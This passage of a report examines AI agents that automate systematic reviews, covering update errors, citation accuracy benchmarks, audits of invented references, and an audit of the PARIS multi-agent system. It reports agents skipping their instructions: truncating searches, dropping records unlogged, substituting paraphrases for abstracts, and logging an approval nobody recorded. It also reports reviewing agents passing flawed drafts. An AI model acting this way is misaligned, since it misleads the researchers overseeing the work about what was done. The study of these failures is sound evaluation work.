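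The time saved is large, but the 192 minutes and the 23 days cover somewhat different processes. An eight-member committee worked for three days on the human group's recommendation, whereas a panel of AI agents and the two specialists produced GUIDE's. The specialists were involved for 65 of the 192 minutes.

GUIDE's first search returned 9,740 records, and the specialists then limited it to randomised trials and systematic reviews, as in the original guideline. They also added costs, which GUIDE had left out of the outcomes. GUIDE itself suggested including a newer type of lens. An update that adds a treatment also needs a search for older studies of that treatment, since the original search may not have covered it.

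Lin and colleagues also tested GUIDE on 12 earlier questions about eye care. Removing both the experts and the second agent lowered the share of eligible studies kept after full-text screening from 89% to 80%, and precision from 85% to 66%. Because the team removed them together, the test doesn't show how much the experts contributed.

With experts and both agents in place, 2% of the extracted data on these questions were wrong, and every error was a missing number. The program alerts an expert only when the agents' answers conflict, and it raised no alert for any of these omissions. On 20 questions from other specialties, 19% of the data were missing. Omissions are especially easy to overlook in an update because if the agent fails to extract a new trial's result, the old estimate stays the same, as it would if there were no new evidence.

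### Repeated updates

The published tests of language models cover a single update, as in GUIDE and for each Cochrane review in the otto-SR test. In *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3*, Kataoka, Takayama and colleagues (2025) developed an extraction system on 290 trials of therapy for insomnia and tested it on trials that included five from an updated search of the same review. LLAMA LIMA has had six versions, but people made the decisions in each.

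Screening errors shouldn't build up over repeated updates if the agent saves its decisions, because it screens each study only once. If it keeps 95% of the eligible studies it screens in each update, it will have kept about 95% of all eligible studies after ten updates. Errors in the text, however, can build up if each update starts from the last version, as in Chen and colleagues' test of repeated revisions.

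Repeated significance tests also raise the risk of a false positive. If a treatment has no effect and reviewers test the pooled result at the usual 5% level after each of ten equal batches of data, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%. Reviewers can therefore report a benefit in one version of a living review and withdraw it in a later one, even if every step is correct. Reviewers can use stricter thresholds that allow for the number of updates. Strohmaier and colleagues use a Bayesian model, which starts from a range of plausible effects and revises it as evidence accumulates.

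Researchers could test repeated updates without waiting years for new studies. They could sort the records of a long-running review by date and have an agent update the review one year at a time, with a correction and a retraction among the updates. Comparing the final version with a review generated from all the records at once would show which findings the updates lost and which outdated conclusions they kept.

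## How does an agent cite its sources, and how often are the citations wrong?

A citation lets a reader check a statement if the cited paper exists and supports it. Early chatbots often cited papers that didn't exist. Most literature-review systems now avoid this by having the model cite from a set of retrieved papers. It is much harder to stop a model from citing a real paper for something the paper doesn't show.

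### Three ways to produce a citation

Without a search tool, a model writes references from memory, predicting what comes next as it does for any other text. The result can look right in every detail even when the cited article doesn't exist. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, describe one such reference from a 2025 study. It cites "Single-session interventions for mental health" in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. The listed authors are real people who have published together, the first author works on this subject, and the volume number fits the year. The DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to an article, begins the same way as that journal's other DOIs.

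*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that answers scientific questions using passages retrieved from 45 million open-access papers. A program splits the papers into 250-word passages. For each question, a search step collects a hundred or more candidates, a second model ranks them, and the best ten go into the prompt, each with a number. The writing model cites a passage by putting its number after a statement, so it never has to produce a title or an author's name.

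An agent can also write a sentence first and then look for a paper that supports it. OpenScholar does this at the end for statements that still lack a citation, using the passages it has already retrieved. With GPT-4o as the writer, removing this final check lowered the citation score on computer-science questions from 39.5 to 30.6 out of 100. Removing the step that ranks passages before writing instead lowered the score to 22.9, so ranking mattered more than the final check.

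Writing a claim first and then searching for a source to support it is risky in a systematic review. A model might write from memory that an antidepressant is safe to continue, then find the one included trial that agrees and overlook three that don't. The sentence would then misrepresent the evidence even though its citation is accurate.

### What a closed-world rule prevents

Under a closed-world rule, the agent may cite only papers in the review's own dataset. The model cites a study by writing its identifier, and ordinary code rejects any identifier that isn't in the dataset. The code then prints the authors, title and journal from the dataset. This keeps invented references out of the report, and the printed details are as accurate as the dataset.

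Copying citation details from a database is much safer than having the model write them. *MuninAI* (2026), which presents a research assistant that groups can run on their own servers, cites a test by Rao and Callison-Burch on 931 papers, in which models consistently got the DOI wrong more often than any other field. A DOI with a single wrong character leads nowhere or to a different paper.

An agent that searches the open web has no fixed list of papers to check its citations against, but code can still look up each DOI or PubMed number. The code also has to compare the title and authors in the database with those in the reference, since a made-up title can come with another paper's DOI.

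Neither method checks whether the cited study supports the sentence. If the model attaches the identifier of study 12 to a finding from study 21, the identifier is still on the list and the lookup still succeeds. *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* lists attributing a finding to the wrong source as a separate risk from citing a study that doesn't exist. A closed-world rule may even encourage some misuse, because when the dataset has no source for a piece of background, the model can either leave the sentence uncited or attach a loosely related study.

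### Kinds of citation error

Several of the examples below use the imaginary sertraline trial.

| Error | Example | Does a lookup find it? |
|---|---|---|
| The paper doesn't exist | The article on single-session interventions | Yes |
| Its details are wrong | A preprint listed as an article in *Nature* | Yes, if the code compares every field |
| It doesn't support the claim | "Sertraline reduced suicide", citing the trial, which reported nothing about suicide | No |
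| It supports a weaker claim | "Sertraline prevents relapse", although a fifth of the patients taking it relapsed | No |
| It is a review, cited in place of the original study | The trial's result, with a citation to a review that mentions the trial | Only if the record gives the type of article |
| A journal has retracted it | The trial, cited after its retraction | Only if the database marks retractions |
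| A needed citation is absent | "Nausea was more common with sertraline", with no source | No, because there is nothing to look up |

Naddaf and Quill report that Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, learned that a paper in a dental journal had cited a paper attributed to him that he didn't recognise. The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference listed the journal as *Nature*, and the DOI didn't lead to the preprint. A co-author of the dental paper traced the error to a suggestion from ChatGPT.

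Researchers could count a reference with false details as invented or as a real one with mistakes, and the choice affects the rate of invented references they report. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, counts a reference as invented only if repeated searches find no matching publication and some of the details are demonstrably false. A reference to a real work that omits the authors or venue doesn't count as invented.

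People also cite papers that don't support their claims. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) distinguishes major errors, where the source doesn't support the claim at all, from minor ones. In one major error, a paper stated that immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, but the sources it cited didn't mention the syndrome. In a minor one, a paper referred to 42 patients when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

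Many researchers also count it as an error to cite a review for another study's result. The review doesn't contain the original evidence and may have misreported it. In a systematic review, this kind of citation can also make one trial look like two sources. An agent can also lose citations late in the process, as ReadingMachine's model did while rewriting themes.

### Citation recall and precision

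Citation recall is the share of statements needing a citation that are fully supported by the sources they cite. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement and are needed to support it. Suppose a report contains these five sentences about the sertraline trial and a second trial.

| Sentence | Cited | Fully supported? | Good citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer patients relapsed on sertraline than on placebo. | Sertraline trial | Yes | 1 of 1 |
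| Nausea was more common with sertraline. | Nothing | No | None given |
| In the sertraline trial, the benefit was smaller after a first episode. | Both trials | Yes, by the sertraline trial | 1 of 2 |
| Sertraline reduced suicide. | Sertraline trial | No | 0 of 1 |
| Both trials were double-blind. | Both trials | Yes | 2 of 2 |

Three of the five sentences have full support, so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations are good, so precision is 67%. Citation F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 63%.

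These measures have the same names as the ones used for screening, but they don't show whether the report covers the evidence. A report that accurately cites 3 of 40 eligible trials could score 100% on both.

Definitions also vary between tests. Asai and colleagues require the citation to be in the sentence itself, and acknowledge that this can be too strict when the next sentence cites the right paper. *DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) also counts citations in neighbouring sentences. For precision, it requires a source to support at least one of the claims in a sentence. If the source cited for "Sertraline reduced relapse and suicide" supported only the claim about relapse, the citation would be precise, but the sentence would fail the benchmark's measure of full support.

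### How people and models judge support

A person checks a citation by finding the relevant passage in the source and comparing it with the sentence. Seven of the studies that Baethge and Jergas reviewed report how well two raters agreed, with an average kappa of 0.73. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If both raters mark 17% of citations as wrong, a kappa of 0.73 means that they agree on about 92% of all citations. But when one rater marks a citation as wrong, the other agrees only about 78% of the time.

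Checking thousands of citations by hand is slow, so most tests of AI systems use a model to do it. The model first identifies which sentences need a citation, then checks whether each cited passage supports its sentence. In the prompts printed in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a concrete factual claim without a citation gets a recall score of zero, and a passage counts as relevant if it supports "some key points" of the statement.

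The result depends on which text the judge is given. Patel and colleagues gave their judge the passages that each AI system had used, but only the titles and abstracts of the papers that human authors had cited. People often cite details from the full text, so the human scores came out too low, and the team replaced them with estimates from a small hand-checked sample. Checking citations against an agent's study summaries would make scores too high. If extraction swapped a trial's arms, a sentence with the wrong direction of effect would match the summary, and the judge would need the paper itself to find the error.

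In a system with several agents, citation errors can occur before an agent writes the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a method that samples up to ten sentences per agent for each of 20 research tasks and checks the citations in each sentence. A developer can then see whether one agent misread the source or a later agent distorted accurate notes.

There is little evidence on how often model judges agree with people about whether a source supports a claim. Patel and colleagues compared their judges with 11 doctoral students and found agreement of 71% on which report was better organised, 83% on which facts were vital and 66% on which references were important. None of these judgements is about citation support, so small differences between systems' citation scores deserve little weight.

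### Tests of AI systems since 2023

The first tests mostly counted invented papers. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) summarise six early studies in which 51% of 732 references were invented. In *Hallucination rates and reference accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for systematic reviews*, Chelli and colleagues (2024) asked chatbots to reproduce the references of 11 reviews. GPT-3.5 invented 39.6% of the references it gave, GPT-4 28.6% and Bard 91.4%. All three models are long out of date.

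OpenScholar's developers measured both kinds of error in November 2024. Without retrieval, GPT-4o and two Llama models invented between 78% and 98% of the papers they cited in computer science and biomedicine. OpenScholar's own small model invented none. The next table gives citation F1, out of 100, on questions that need several papers to answer.

| System | Computer science | Mixed fields | Biomedicine | Neuroscience |
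|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without retrieval | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o with retrieved passages | 31.1 | 31.5 | 36.3 | 21.9 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 39.5 | 37.5 | 51.5 | 43.5 |
| OpenScholar with Llama 3.1 70B | 45.9 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 63.1 |
| PaperQA2 | 48.0 | 47.2 | 56.7 | 56.0 |

PaperQA2, another literature agent, used GPT-4o to rank and summarise passages and to write the answer. Its citations were about as good as OpenScholar's. Retrieval eliminated invented papers in this test, but many statements still lacked a supporting citation, partly because the strict scoring gave no credit for a citation in the next sentence. The scores for models without retrieval may also be slightly too low, because the judge had only the abstracts of any real papers they cited.

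OpenScholar appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. Its developers have since built on it with DR Tulu, which searches in several steps and writes longer reports, according to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026).

Results for commercial deep-research tools vary widely. In DeepResearch Bench, a 2025 test of 100 doctoral-level tasks, the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI's tool and 94% from Claude with search. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports these figures and points out that the test assumes every link works. The test therefore can't show how many links were invented.

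OpenAI's tool scored much lower on DeepScholar-Bench, a benchmark from August 2025. Each system received the abstract of one of 63 recent papers and had to write that paper's related-work section, searching only the preprint server that hosts those papers. Patel and colleagues compared existing tools with their own pipeline, which filters and ranks the search results before a model writes the text.

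| System | Citations that support a claim | Sentences fully supported | Important references included |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 40% | 14% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4 with search | 70% | 76% | 13% |
| Patel and colleagues' pipeline, with GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 90% | 15% |
| Human authors | about 90% | about 85% | 100% by definition |

The pipeline's citations were much more accurate than those of the search agent that used the same Claude model, so the way a system retrieves and passes on its sources strongly affects citation accuracy. Its accuracy score matches the estimate for human authors. But it included only 15% of the references that a good section should have cited, which again shows that accurate citations don't guarantee complete coverage.

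OpenAI's tool scored 40% in one test and 78% in the other, although both measure whether citations support claims. The tasks differed, and the tool could search the whole web in only one of them. Readers can therefore learn little about a product from a citation score unless the test resembles their intended use. In DRACO, a 2026 test built from real requests to Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Citation quality was one of the two weakest areas across systems.

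Newer tools still invent references under some conditions. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, published in July 2026, found no invented references in cardiology when each tool was asked for up to ten references. When asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references (17%). All ten came after the eleventh reference on a list, and nine were on one broad, emerging topic. The tool may have filled the list from memory after running out of good search results. Systematic reviews often need long lists, so asking for every eligible paper is safer than asking for a fixed number.

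*Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* found more invented citations in September 2026, when it tested five models on questions about orthodontics. Of 457 answers with citations, 69 had none that the researchers could verify. Those 69 answers gave 143 DOIs, none of them registered. The hallucination rate here also depends heavily on the definition. Of all 500 answers, 90% contained a hallucination if citations that nobody could assess were counted, and 74% if they weren't.

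### Invented references in published papers

Audits of published papers can overcount invented references, because a checking tool may label a real paper as invented when it fails to find it. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examined 50 surveys of language-model research and cut its own earlier estimate of invented references from 17% to about 0.14%. Most of the apparent inventions had come from errors in extracting and classifying the references.

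Naddaf and Quill worked with the company Grounded AI to screen more than 4,000 publications from 2025. They checked the 100 most suspicious by hand and found that 65 contained at least one reference to a publication that didn't seem to exist. If the same rate, 65 in about 4,000, held for all 7 million or so scholarly publications of that year, more than 110,000 would be affected. The true number is probably higher, because the tool had flagged a few hundred more publications that weren't checked by hand.

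Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers against several databases and measured the share without a matching title. That share was stable until late 2022, so they treated it as the ordinary error rate and counted only the later increase as invented, without judging individual references. By August 2025, the increase had reached 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles, and 1.91% in SSRN, a collection of social-science preprints. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Of the unmatched references they followed from biology preprints to journal versions, 85% remained.

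Topaz and colleagues published another audit as a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. It found 4,046 invented references among 97.1 million, or about 1 in 24,000, according to the University of Eastern Finland, which took part. The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in early 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

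The *Lancet* audit's rate of 1 in 24,000 is far below the 0.27%, or 1 in 370, that Zhao and colleagues found in PubMed Central. The *Lancet* rate is an average that includes years when invented references were rarer, but the audit's method probably explains more of the gap. *Practical Neurology* notes that the audit excluded references without a PubMed identifier. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so this step probably removed many of the invented references.

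In the *Lancet* audit, review articles had a 57% higher rate of invented references than other papers. Resnik and Hosseini argue in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* that citations can function as data in review articles. An invented reference in the introduction to a lab study may be harmless, but one among the studies included in a systematic review adds a result that nobody obtained.

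### Have unsupported claims become the main error?

In systems that cite only retrieved papers, citation errors have shifted from invented papers to real papers that don't support the claims they are cited for. OpenScholar gives the clearest evidence because its developers measured both errors in one study. With retrieval, invented papers fell from most of the cited papers to none, but citation F1, a score out of 100 for how well citations support the text, was only between 38 and 63. Almost none of the citations that models wrote from memory had any support either, so the shift doesn't mean that models became worse at representing their sources. The lack of support hardly mattered when most of the cited papers didn't exist.

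The change is less complete for general chatbots, as the cardiology and orthodontics tests show. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references in published papers were still increasing when their data ended. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared, and they suggest that new AI search and research tools may have contributed. The spread of retrieval evidently hasn't kept invented references out of the literature, though many authors may still be using chatbots without it.

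Even so, unsupported claims were the more common error in published papers long before language models. Baethge and Jergas combined 46 studies of about 32,000 citations in medicine, made between 1984 and 2022. They found that 16.9% of the citations were wrong in some way and 8.0% had major errors, and that these rates did not improve over time. The 16.9% includes citations of a secondary source, which made up 5.3% in the studies that counted them. At these rates, a paper with 100 citations would have about eight that seriously misrepresent their source. At the PubMed Central rate for 2025, the same paper would have a 24% chance of containing at least one invented reference, if such references were spread evenly.

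Zhao and colleagues also consider misused real papers more common than invented references, but they didn't measure the misuse. Nobody seems to have tracked both errors across several generations of models with the same questions and judge. The fall in invented references is well established for systems with retrieval, but without such a test it is unclear how much better newer models have become at citing a paper only for what it shows.

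## How does an agent organise the written review, and do its numbers agree?

Once an agent has a summary of every included study, it has to choose the review's sections and decide where each study belongs. It also has to keep the numbers consistent. For example, the number of included studies appears in the abstract, the methods, the flow diagram and the results, which different agents may write.

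### Drafting from an outline

Most systems plan an outline before they write. The agent groups the studies, proposes sections, assigns studies to them, drafts each section in a separate call, and revises the result. In the antidepressant review, the call that writes about side effects would receive only the trials that measured them. The calls can run in parallel, but none has access to what the others are writing, so two sections may repeat a result or give conflicting totals. The agent has to find these problems during revision.

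*Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes STORM, an early system of this kind. STORM reads the tables of contents of related Wikipedia articles and derives several perspectives on the topic from them. For each perspective, one model plays a writer who asks questions and another plays an expert who answers them from web searches. STORM drafts an outline from the topic alone, improves it using these conversations, and then writes the sections in parallel.

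In a test on 100 topics, STORM's articles mentioned 14.1% of the people, places and other named things in the human-written versions. Without the outline stage, the share fell to 7.4%. A model rated the articles' organisation no lower without the outline, so the outline seems to have helped mainly with coverage. Experienced Wikipedia editors preferred STORM to a simpler outline-first system in 26 of 40 comparisons, but found that STORM sometimes invented connections between unrelated facts.

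*AutoSurvey* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to research surveys. It retrieves 1,200 abstracts, splits them at random into batches that fit the model's context window, and has the model write an outline for each batch. It then merges the outlines into one with eight sections. For each subsection, it retrieves 60 papers and writes from the first 1,500 tokens of each. Finally, it revises each subsection with the neighbouring ones as context.

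For surveys of 64,000 tokens, model judges rated AutoSurvey's structure 4.33 out of 5, compared with 3.66 for a model that wrote from start to finish without an outline. Removing the revision step barely changed the average content score, from 4.57 to 4.56. A revision step that uses only the neighbouring text can't detect conflicting counts in distant sections, such as between the second and the seventh.

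Later developers put more work into the outline, as *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes. *SurveyForge* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2025), for example, models its outlines on those of human-written surveys. *SurveyWeave* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) drafts several outlines, each dividing the field differently, then picks one and adds useful parts of the others. It then writes a short trial draft, which exposes overlap between sections before the full writing starts. If a problem appears later, the system can still change the outline and reassign the papers.

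In a test with model judges, SurveyWeave scored 88.5 out of 100, and 84.0 when its steps ran only once in a fixed order. On the full set of 36 topics, it scored 87.5 and AutoSurvey scored 77.8, with both running on GPT-6.1 Sol. About three points of that gap come from figures, which AutoSurvey doesn't draw. GPT-6.1 Sol also did part of the judging, so it was rating its own writing.

SurveyWeave ranks the papers in each section by citations or a quality score and writes from the highest-ranked ones. That would be wrong for a systematic review, which has to account for every included study, however obscure.

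Some systems assign most papers to the wrong sections. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InsightRAG*, measured the accuracy of this step on ten computer-science topics. AutoSurvey scored 16% and SurveyForge 13%, while a plain language model and InsightRAG both scored about 75%. InsightRAG lets each section cite only its assigned papers, which prevents stray citations but also keeps a misplaced study out of the section where it belongs.

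### Sections by theme, by outcome or by study

An agent could give each of the 40 antidepressant trials its own subsection. These are easy to write because each call needs only one study summary, but readers then have to combine the results themselves. A table is a better place for the details of each trial.

Themes suit a scoping review, which maps what researchers have studied, but they tend to overlap. If the agent proposes "long-term treatment" and "preventing relapse" as themes, the same result could go under either heading, or under both with different numbers. The agent also derives themes from the studies it has, so it won't propose a section on something that no study measured.

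A systematic review of treatments is usually better organised by outcome. The protocol names the outcomes before the search, so the agent can't choose headings that make the findings look better. The model call that writes the section on relapse receives all the trials that measured it, together with the pooled result. If no trial reported on suicide, that section stays in the review so that readers can see the gap. A trial that measured three outcomes has to appear in three sections, so InsightRAG's rule of assigning each paper to exactly one section would omit two of its results.

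### How PARIS produces a review

PARIS, the system by Cruz and colleagues, turns a one-sentence question into a draft manuscript. A "conductor" agent runs 15 specialised agents in a fixed order, three of them only when needed. Each agent has an instruction file that lists its task, the files it reads, the files it must write and the rules it must follow. The agents share information only through saved files. Before each new step, the conductor checks that the previous agent's output file exists and has the right form.

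The first agent breaks the question into concepts, with synonyms and terms to exclude, and the next agent searches up to six databases. A screening agent scores each record from 0 to 10 and normally accepts those that score at least 4. A researcher decides on each borderline record at the first of three human checkpoints. Borderline records are those that score 3, or that score 4 and have an ambiguous abstract.

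Other agents build the dataset, look for gaps in the literature, and calculate a QualityScore from 0 to 100. The score measures how balanced and well connected the included papers are, but it doesn't show how many relevant papers the search missed. At the second checkpoint, the researcher decides whether to improve the collection before going on.

A writing agent proposes an outline and waits for the researcher's approval, which is the third checkpoint. It then writes the draft under a closed-world citation rule. A reviewing agent compares the draft with the saved files, scores it on ten aspects, and can ask for up to three rounds of revision. Later, the append-only updater can repeat the searches and add new papers.

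### Two runs and what the audit found

Cruz and colleagues ran PARIS on two topics in October 2026 and then audited the files that each run had left behind.

| | Chatbots and university students' learning | AI methods for systematic reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Records screened | 388 | 131 |
| Studies included | 100 | 123 |
| Groups of studies | Four outcomes | Ten themes |
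| Works cited in the draft | 100 | 28 |
| Verdict of the reviewing agent | Minor revision | Accept with minor revisions |

The evidence comes from only one run per topic, and the people who built the system also audited it. For the chatbot run, the model that conducted the review also wrote the paper's account of it. Nobody compared either set of included studies with an independent human team's choices, so the audit shows how the process went wrong but not how many eligible studies it lost.

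The draft from the methods run cites only 28 works, so it omits at least 95 of the run's 123 included studies. The closed-world rule doesn't prevent such omissions.

In the methods run, the search agent was supposed to go through every page of results from OpenAlex, a free index of research. Instead, it used a web tool that cut off long pages, so it captured only the first five or six records for most of its 25 OpenAlex queries. It also dropped records it considered off-topic without logging them. The run's 94% inclusion rate therefore makes the search look far more precise than it was.

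The same tool didn't return the abstracts, so the agent saved a one-sentence paraphrase of each page in the abstract field. The median paraphrase was 68 characters long, the same as "A double-blind trial of sertraline for preventing relapse in adults." A sentence like this leaves out the comparison group and how long the trial lasted, but the screening agent had nothing else to judge. Every later analysis of the abstracts also used these paraphrases.

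**Four counts of included papers.** The files of the methods run disagree about how many papers the review included:

| File | Included papers |
|---|---|
| Screening agent's summary | 114 |
| Its table of themes | 117 |
| Its log of individual decisions | 125 |
| Dataset behind the written review | 123 |

The decision log lists 133 records, of which 125 passed screening and 8 failed. When another agent built the dataset, it lost two accepted records and one rejected record, and added a duplicate. This left 131 records, 123 of them included. Both versions add up (133 − 8 = 125 and 131 − 8 = 123), so checking the arithmetic in a flow diagram would not have revealed the missing records. Finding them requires comparing the two lists record by record.

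According to the methods run's progress file, the user approved the outline. But the outline is still labelled "awaiting conductor approval", and the log contains no decision, so nobody can tell from these files whether a person approved it.

In the chatbot run, the researcher twice told the conductor to decide on the borderline records. The conductor wrote its own inclusion rule and decided on all 72, accepting 25. It went against the screening agent's recommendation in 15 cases. It saved a reason for each decision, but PARIS cannot distinguish a delegated decision from a human one. In the methods run, the researcher made the decisions and rejected all seven borderline records, including three that the screening agent had recommended.

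The second checkpoint was more useful. The chatbot run's first search had taken only the first page of results for each query, and just one of the 79 included studies was from before 2023. After seeing this, the researcher asked for a better collection. A second search raised the number of pre-2023 studies to 19, so the review could cover chatbots from before ChatGPT. QualityScore rose from 74.6 to 81.9, but the improved collection would have scored only 74.0 with the software's default setting for linking papers, so the score was less informative than the list of specific gaps.

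The improvement also exposed a weakness of append-only files. After the second search, one step read the old screening report, with 79 included studies, instead of the combined one with 100. The step failed, so the mistake was easy to notice. If it had finished, the old count could have ended up in the manuscript.

### What the reviewing agent caught

In the chatbot run, the reviewing agent used scripts for much of its checklist. It confirmed that every cited paper was in the dataset, that the counts in the flow diagram matched the screening files, and that all 39 quotations matched their sources. It also spot-checked 68 numbers and reported 14 minor problems. The next table lists some errors it caught and some it missed across the two runs.

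| Error | Run | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong count of language-model studies in one section | Chatbots | Yes |
| Two overstated generalisations | Chatbots | Yes |
| Six publication years that differed between files | Chatbots | Yes |
| Figures numbered differently in the images and the text | Chatbots | No |
| Four different counts of included papers | Methods | No |
| Truncated search results and paraphrased abstracts | Methods | No |

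In the methods run, the reviewing agent asked for a statement that the review was unregistered, a note on publication bias, and a check of two factual claims. It also accepted QualityScore as a substitute for a risk-of-bias assessment, although QualityScore doesn't measure risk of bias.

A reviewer that compares a draft with the dataset can find discrepancies between them. But the comparison won't reveal that the search was cut short, because the draft and the dataset will agree and both will be incomplete. Zhang and colleagues, who designed SurveyWeave, observe that agents tend to trust their inputs completely and rarely check the output of earlier steps. This tendency doesn't excuse the missed counts, because PARIS's checklist for the reviewing agent explicitly includes comparing counts with the decision log.

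A favourable verdict is also weak evidence that the numbers are right. In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) changed five numbers in the text of each of 60 recent papers, then had three models review them. More than 90% of the reviews quoted at least one wrong number, but the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. For two of the models, this drop was smaller than the usual difference between two reviews of the same unchanged paper. A system that revises a draft until its score stops rising may therefore leave known errors in place. It should act on the reviewer's comments instead.

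### Why the agents skipped written instructions

PARIS instructed its search agent to fetch every page of results. But the conductor checked only that an output file existed and had the right form, so a file would pass whether it had five records per query or five hundred. Nothing stopped the run when an agent took a shortcut, so each rule worked only if the model followed it.

In the chatbot run, the conductor recounted the records from the decision logs at every step, and the counts in the screening files stayed consistent. A model writes the numbers in a summary as text, so they can change each time an agent rewrites them. A recount uses the individual decisions, so earlier mistakes in the summaries don't affect it.

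The two runs don't prove that recounting made the difference, because the chatbot run also used a stronger model. The recount itself depended on a written instruction, which the conductor happened to follow. Recounting also can't resolve differences in how agents define a category. Even in the chatbot run, one agent reported 13 studies of older chatbots and two others reported 19, because their definitions differed and the dataset had no column for this.

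*PaperAnchor* reports a controlled test of whether a written instruction is enough. Nguyen and Bagci had a model accompany each number it wrote with a short piece of code that calculates the number from the raw data. Their program runs the code and compares the result with the text. They planted up to six wrong numbers in each of 24 drafts of machine-learning papers and asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to revise the drafts under different conditions.

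| Condition | Wrong numbers left per draft |
|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 |
| Instructions and a check the model could run | 2.96 |
| Random refusal of edits, without a check | 2.71 |
| Check that runs automatically after every edit | 0 |

The check removed every planted error when it ran automatically, but it was almost useless when the model had to run it itself. Other models did better with the optional check. Claude Haiku 5.5 left about one error in seven and Claude Opus 5.5 left none, although Opus was tested on only eight drafts. The automatic check left no errors with any of these models.

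In a review, a single line of code could count the accepted records to give the number of included studies. If an agent wrongly wrote 117, the program would immediately return the correct number. The line has to read the decision log, however, because the same count on PARIS's dataset would return 123 and hide the loss of two papers. The program also can't check whether the code counts the right thing. In one case, the check passed even though the code counted 14 data series and the sentence referred to the 12 distinct ones.

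A simpler check, searching the files for each number in the text, would miss most errors of this kind. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers written by research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A search for the value alone accepted 87% to 95% of these. The study left out whole numbers, so it doesn't cover counts of papers, but PARIS has the same problem. A search for 114, 117, 123 or 125 would succeed because each is in one of its files.

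### Which PRISMA items PARIS supports

Cruz and colleagues also went through the 27 items of the PRISMA checklist and judged how far PARIS supplies what each one requires.

| Support | Items |
|---|---|
| Full (8) | Rationale, objectives, eligibility criteria, information sources, search strategy, study selection, study characteristics, discussion |
| Partial (11) | Title, abstract, selection process, data collection, data items, synthesis methods, results of individual studies, results of syntheses, registration and protocol, competing interests, availability of data and code |
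| None (8) | Risk of bias (methods and results), reporting bias (methods and results), certainty of the evidence (methods and results), effect measures, funding |

Seven of the eight unsupported items concern how large an effect is or how far readers can trust the evidence for it. PARIS has no step that calculates effects or appraises studies. The eighth is the funding statement, which the researchers have to supply themselves. Most of the fully supported items describe what the reviewers looked for and what they found, which the saved files can document. The item on the selection process is only partly supported because a single model screens every record that isn't borderline.

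These ratings are based on PARIS's instructions and code, so a particular run can fall short of them. Study selection is rated fully supported because PARIS is supposed to log a reason for every exclusion, but in the methods run the search agent discarded records without logging them, so the number it excluded is unknown. Cruz and colleagues consider the output closer to a scoping review than to a systematic review of effects. To produce a systematic review of effects, a team would have to extract the effects, assess each study's risk of bias, and judge the certainty of the results separately.

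## Do the written conclusions match the evidence?

A review can have accurate citations and consistent counts and still reach a conclusion that its studies don't support. A sound conclusion includes the direction and size of the effect, how uncertain it is, and which people it applies to. It also includes any disagreement between the studies and any weaknesses in them. The next table shows these details for the antidepressant review by Kato and colleagues.

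| Element | Sound version | How a summary can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Fewer patients relapsed on the drug | The drug increased relapse |
| Size | 21% relapsed, against 40% on placebo | "Greatly reduces relapse" |
| Uncertainty | Odds ratio 0.38, 95% interval 0.33 to 0.43 | "Proven to prevent relapse" |
| Population | People who had recovered from major depression on an antidepressant | "People with depression" |
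| Disagreement | Whether the trials differed by more than chance | "Studies consistently show" |
| Quality | About half of the patients left the trials early | Not mentioned |

The statement "Antidepressants prevent relapse" gives the correct direction of the effect but nothing more. A patient who wants to stop the drug would also want to know that about 60% of participants who switched to placebo did not relapse during the trials.

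### Four trials that seem to show no effect

A summary can get even the direction wrong if it is based on how many studies were statistically significant. Suppose four trials of a drug each find a log risk ratio of −0.15 (a 14% lower risk) with a standard error of 0.10. Each trial's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.346 to 0.046, which includes zero, so no trial is significant alone. A summary based on the number of significant results would report that none of the four trials found an effect.

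Inverse-variance pooling gives a log risk ratio with a standard error of 0.05 and an interval from −0.248 to −0.052. This corresponds to a risk ratio of 0.86, with an interval from 0.78 to 0.95, so the trials together are good evidence of a benefit. The count is misleading because it treats "not significant" as "no effect", when each trial was too small to detect the benefit on its own.

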